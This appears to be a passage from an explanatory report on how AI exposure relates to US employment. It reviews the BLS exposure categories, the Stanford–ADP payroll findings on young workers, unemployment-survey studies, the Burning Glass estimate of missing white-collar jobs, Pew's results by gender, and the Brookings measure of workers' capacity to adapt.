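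### The government's exposure categories

The US government has tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, published in August 2026, sort 831 occupations into four groups: low, moderate, high and very high. The bureau, which produces the official US job figures, used three theoretical measures and two based on use:

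- Felten and colleagues' index of AI and human abilities
- the scores from *GPTs are GPTs*
- scores by Eisfeldt and colleagues, who had GPT-3.5 apply a version of the same rubric
- Anthropic's observed exposure
- a Microsoft measure based on what people ask its Copilot assistant to do

The bureau converted every score into a percentile rank, which shows how an occupation compares with others on the same measure. It then took the median of the three theoretical ranks and the median of the two usage ranks. An occupation with theoretical ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and usage ranks of 0.7 and 0.3 would get 0.8 for potential and 0.5 for use. An algorithm then grouped occupations with similar pairs of numbers.

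Using five sources makes the result less dependent on any one team's choices, but three of them share much of the same judgement about what LLMs can do. Eisfeldt and colleagues borrowed Eloundou's rubric, and Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou's team rated it as exposed. The theoretical measures, which make up half of the method, also assume AI no more capable than what was available in mid-2023, three years before the categories came out.

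The bureau says the categories do not forecast employment, wages or productivity. They also do not estimate how likely employers are to adopt AI or replace workers with it, or distinguish automation from augmentation. A "very high" rating is relative to other occupations, and a "low" rating does not mean that a job is safe.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a different method for its job projections. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that the bureau assumes technology will progress at its historical pace and adjusts for AI only where it finds convincing evidence. A job can therefore be rated as highly exposed and still be projected to grow. TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that 206 occupations are in the "very high" exposure group, including customer service representatives and web developers. By 2035, the bureau expects employment to fall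 by 5 percent for customer service representatives and to grow by nearly 4 percent for web developers.

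## Employment in exposed jobs since 2023

Economists can now use more than three years of payroll records and household surveys since ChatGPT came out to check whether exposed occupations have lost workers. They have found little sign of this in the workforce as a whole. The evidence is stronger for people in their early twenties, but nobody has established how much of the change is due to AI.

### Young workers in payroll records

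The clearest sign of lost work comes from payroll records at ADP, the largest payroll company in the US. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used these records in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to September 2025. The three Stanford economists kept only firms that appeared in every month, so that ADP gaining or losing a client would not look like a change in employment. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, using the GPT-4 version of Eloundou's beta score.

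Between late 2022 and September 2025, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 6 percent among workers aged 22 to 25 and rose by 6 to 9 percent among older workers. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 percent from its peak in late 2022. Employment of health aides, who have low exposure, grew faster among young workers than among older workers.

These figures alone do not show that AI was the cause. Interest rates, for example, rose steeply in 2022, which may have hurt firms that employ many young programmers. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors therefore compared workers within the same firm in the same month, which removes the effect of anything that affects all of a firm's staff equally. Employment of young workers in the most exposed jobs still fell 16 percent relative to that of young workers in the least exposed. This comparison cannot rule out that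 firms cut programmers in particular for some reason other than AI.

Entry-level employment fell in occupations where people mostly used Claude to automate tasks, and grew in those where they mostly used it for help. Salary trends were similar across workers' ages and levels of AI exposure.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that LLMs compete most directly with codified knowledge, such as that in textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have plenty of this but little of the tacit knowledge gained on the job. If so, experience should protect workers less in jobs where there is less to learn over time. Consistent with this, in occupations with few college graduates, employment in more and less exposed jobs diverged among workers up to age 40.

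The same team updated the results in August 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen report that between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Exposed employment is therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace:

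0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

The gap grew from 15 percent to 19 percent in a year. Nearly half of the 19 percent comes from growth in less exposed jobs, and some of the people in those jobs might otherwise have become programmers or customer service agents. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer young people, not by letting more of them go.

The update also weakens one of the team's arguments. With improved data, the estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point in the same direction but depend more on how the researchers set up the calculation. The gap also shrinks when they account for education, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Some of the divergence started before many people used generative AI. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when the researchers leave out technology firms or account for remote work.

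Workers in their late twenties may now be affected too. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that employment of 26- to 30-year-olds fell 2.1 percent in highly exposed jobs and rose 1.8 percent in the least exposed jobs between July 2025 and July 2026.

Studies that don't rely on ADP have given mixed results. According to a policy brief from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), other researchers have found similar declines in the hiring of young exposed workers in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. That is early for an effect of ChatGPT, which came out on November 30 of that year. A study in Denmark that the Stanford team cites found minimal effects on the earnings and hours of entry-level workers.

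### The workforce as a whole

In *AI and Jobs* (August 2025), Eckhardt and Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, looked for harm from AI among workers of all ages. They used the monthly government survey behind the official unemployment rate. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the fifth of workers most exposed to AI and by 0.94 points among the least exposed fifth.

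Displaced workers are not always counted as unemployed, so Eckhardt and Goldschlag also looked for other signs of displacement. Exposed workers were no more likely than before to leave the labour force, change occupation or move to a less exposed one. Employment in the industries with the most exposed workers had risen steadily since the pandemic.

The main results use the index by Felten and colleagues, but Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated the tests with four other measures. With two of these, unemployment among the most exposed workers rose by 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points relative to everyone else. An LLM assigned the exposure scores in both, and one was the GPT-4 score that the Stanford team used. The choice of index may therefore explain a little of the disagreement between the two studies.

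Sample size probably explains more. The government survey reaches roughly 44,000 to 51,000 employed people of all ages each month, while the ADP sample includes at least 250,000 aged 22 to 25 alone. Eckhardt and Goldschlag found unemployment rising slowly among young workers and recent graduates, whether or not they were exposed, but a survey of this size can easily miss a change in such a small group. It was also early to expect large effects. Only about 9 percent of businesses told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services, and in surveys, about 95 percent of firms reported no net effect on their employment.

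Timing and low adoption explain what happened in 2026 less well. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the same government survey to study unemployment in June, July and August, when many graduates are looking for their first job. They compared recent graduates with older graduates and with young people who had no degree. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike compared with earlier summers, and did not rise significantly relative to either group. Counting people who wanted a job but were not officially unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase.

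This result and the Stanford one can both be true, because a graduate who works in a shop after failing to find a programming job is not unemployed. That graduate could still lose a lot of pay and experience.

Remote work and a general fall in job openings may also explain young people's difficulties. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that graduates' unemployment in 2026 was linked to whether an occupation allows remote work. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Stanford and ADP have new payroll data on Gen Z women*, reports that economists at the New York Fed attributed a large share of rising youth unemployment to remote work. The article also reports a St. Louis Fed finding that a general fall in job openings accounted for most of the deterioration since 2023, with AI a secondary factor. The Stanford team says its own result holds after every adjustment it tried for remote work.

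### How an older forecast did

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), by economists at the Chicago Fed and a co-author, compares employment and pay across occupations in 2019 and 2024. It groups occupations first by Frey and Osborne's 2013 automation probabilities, then by a score based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot for. Occupations with high Copilot scores gained jobs and pay overall. Those that Frey and Osborne had rated high or medium risk did worse on employment than those rated low risk, though pay rose in all three groups.

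Frey and Osborne's forecast, made before LLMs, was therefore better at identifying weak occupations than a measure of where people use LLMs. This is possibly because many of the jobs on their high-risk list had been shrinking for decades and could have kept shrinking without ChatGPT. The comparison cannot separate that older trend from the effects of the pandemic, which occurred between the two years compared. It also combines workers of all ages, so growth among 45-year-olds could hide a fall in hiring among 23-year-olds.

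### The missing white-collar jobs

A larger estimate of lost work appeared in November 2026. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former US commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, projected the 2005–2019 growth trend in white-collar employment forward to the present. Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that there would have been about 33.4 million such jobs if the trend had continued, but there were only 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, or about 4.5 percent.

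White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. Fewer than half of the missing jobs, then, existed in April 2023 and have since disappeared. The others are jobs that employers would have added if growth had continued at its old pace, so the total depends on whether that pace was reasonable to expect. The researchers say the missing workers were never hired, which fits the Stanford finding about how firms have adjusted.

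They name AI as only one possible cause. Higher interest rates may have discouraged hiring, and many companies hired unusually large numbers of people during the pandemic and have been shrinking since. Comparing employment with a trend line cannot separate these causes, because each of them would leave employment below the line.

The timing also suggests that AI did not start the decline. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) covers earlier work by Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, on a group of industries he calls the white-collar core. These industries account for about 20 percent of US employment and more than 40 percent of output. Employment in them peaked in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, before employers could have done much with it. By early 2026 it had fallen 1.9 percent, while other private employment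 had grown 4.1 percent. In the 2010s the same industries had added an average of 569,000 jobs a year.

Their output kept growing as their workforce shrank. This could be because AI was doing some of the work, or because companies had hired more people than they needed and then let staff numbers fall gradually.

The job advertisements in the November report point more specifically to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the share of postings for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed. Interest rates could explain the difference only if they particularly affected junior hiring in those industries.

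### Whether women have lost more work

Pew tested whether employment had changed differently for men and women. In October 2026, *Men Are Experiencing More Job Growth Than Women in AI-Exposed Occupations* (Smith 2026) used the government's household survey to compare employment in 2017–19 with employment from January 2023 to June 2026. Pew had already replaced the 2023 ranking with a new score that runs from 0, for the least exposed of 480 occupations, to 3.5.

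A local news report, *Men see stronger job growth than women in AI-exposed occupations, Pew finds* (2026), gives some of the scores. Construction labourers are at 0.70, home health aides at 1.14, bank tellers at 1.64 and accountants at 3.09. Pew compared men's and women's growth within each occupation and estimated how it changed with each extra point of exposure:

| Education | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
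| High school diploma or less | +8.8% | −9.5% |
| Some college, no bachelor's degree | +3.6% | −6.0% |
| Bachelor's degree or more | +0.8% (not significant) | +0.7% (not significant) |
| All workers | +6.3% | +0.2% |

The −9.5 percent describes how employment growth differed between occupations, not the share of women without a college education who lost their jobs. Bank tellers score half a point higher than home health aides, so among women with no more than a high school diploma, Pew's estimate implies employment growth about 5 percent lower for tellers.

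In Pew's model, employment in the most exposed occupations grew by 17.8 percent for men and 0.5 percent for women. In the least exposed occupations, men's employment fell by 4.9 percent and women's hardly changed.

Adkins (2026) explains in *Women's jobs show greater vulnerability to AI than men's* that the gains for men without degrees in highly exposed jobs involve relatively few men, because many men without degrees drive trucks, work in construction or move freight.

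Pew says its figures show an association and do not establish that AI caused the difference. The comparison skips 2020 to 2022, so the difference between the two periods includes any change during the pandemic. If offices switched to online booking in 2021 and needed fewer receptionists, Pew's method would link the lost jobs to AI exposure even though no LLM was involved.

Education could have a similar effect. As more women earn degrees, employers can replace a retiring secretary who has a high school diploma with a college graduate. Employment of less educated women in exposed office jobs would then fall even if the number of those jobs stayed the same. The near-zero result for women as a whole is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

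Lichtenberg reports that in Stanford's payroll data, women aged 22 to 25 had slower employment growth than men at every level of exposure to AI. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, employment grew by 1.3 percent a year for women and 2.7 percent for men after late 2022. In the most exposed fifth, it shrank by 4.5 percent for women and 2.5 percent for men. The gap was 1.4 percentage points in the least exposed fifth and 2 points in the most exposed, and the researchers concluded that it did not vary noticeably with exposure.

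The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Pew covers all ages, starts from an earlier period and finds its widest gaps among people without degrees. But the Stanford figures make it less likely that AI affects men and women in the same job very differently. The researchers attribute most of the difference to the jobs men and women hold. In their sample, 43.8 percent of women and 32.4 percent of men were in the most exposed group of occupations. If men and women in that group lost jobs at the same rate, the share of all women in the sample who lost jobs this way would be about a third higher than the share of men.

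### Back-office jobs and the capacity to adapt

Job cuts reported in 2026 included customer service and other support jobs, but employers seldom said that AI had taken over the tasks. According to Broady and colleagues, the clothing company H&M announced plans in February to lay off 181 people at a customer service centre in Chicago and did not mention AI. Meta linked a planned cut of 10 percent of its staff to changes in how it used AI.

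Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, counted 300,749 planned job cuts in the US from January to April 2026. It suggested that technology companies might be moving money from salaries to AI even where AI was not replacing the jobs being cut. An exposure score would be a poor guide to which workers lose their jobs because of this spending.

How much harm a layoff does depends on what the worker can do next. In *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) estimated workers' adaptive capacity, which is how well they could find other work if displaced, based on savings, age, transferable skills and nearby opportunities. They did the work for Brookings, in association with the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

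Of 37.1 million highly exposed workers, 26.5 million were in occupations with a high average capacity to adapt. Web designers, for example, are highly exposed but likely to cope. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, had little capacity to adapt. Women made up 86 percent of this group.

This measure is a better guide to who might need help than exposure alone, and it separates professionals from clerical workers, whom the Times's description grouped together. But it uses averages for each occupation, so it can be wrong about a web designer with no savings or a secretary with plenty. It is also built for people who lose a job they already have. So far the clearest losses have been among people in their early twenties whom firms did not hire, and the measure is not designed to identify them because it counts advanced age as a disadvantage.
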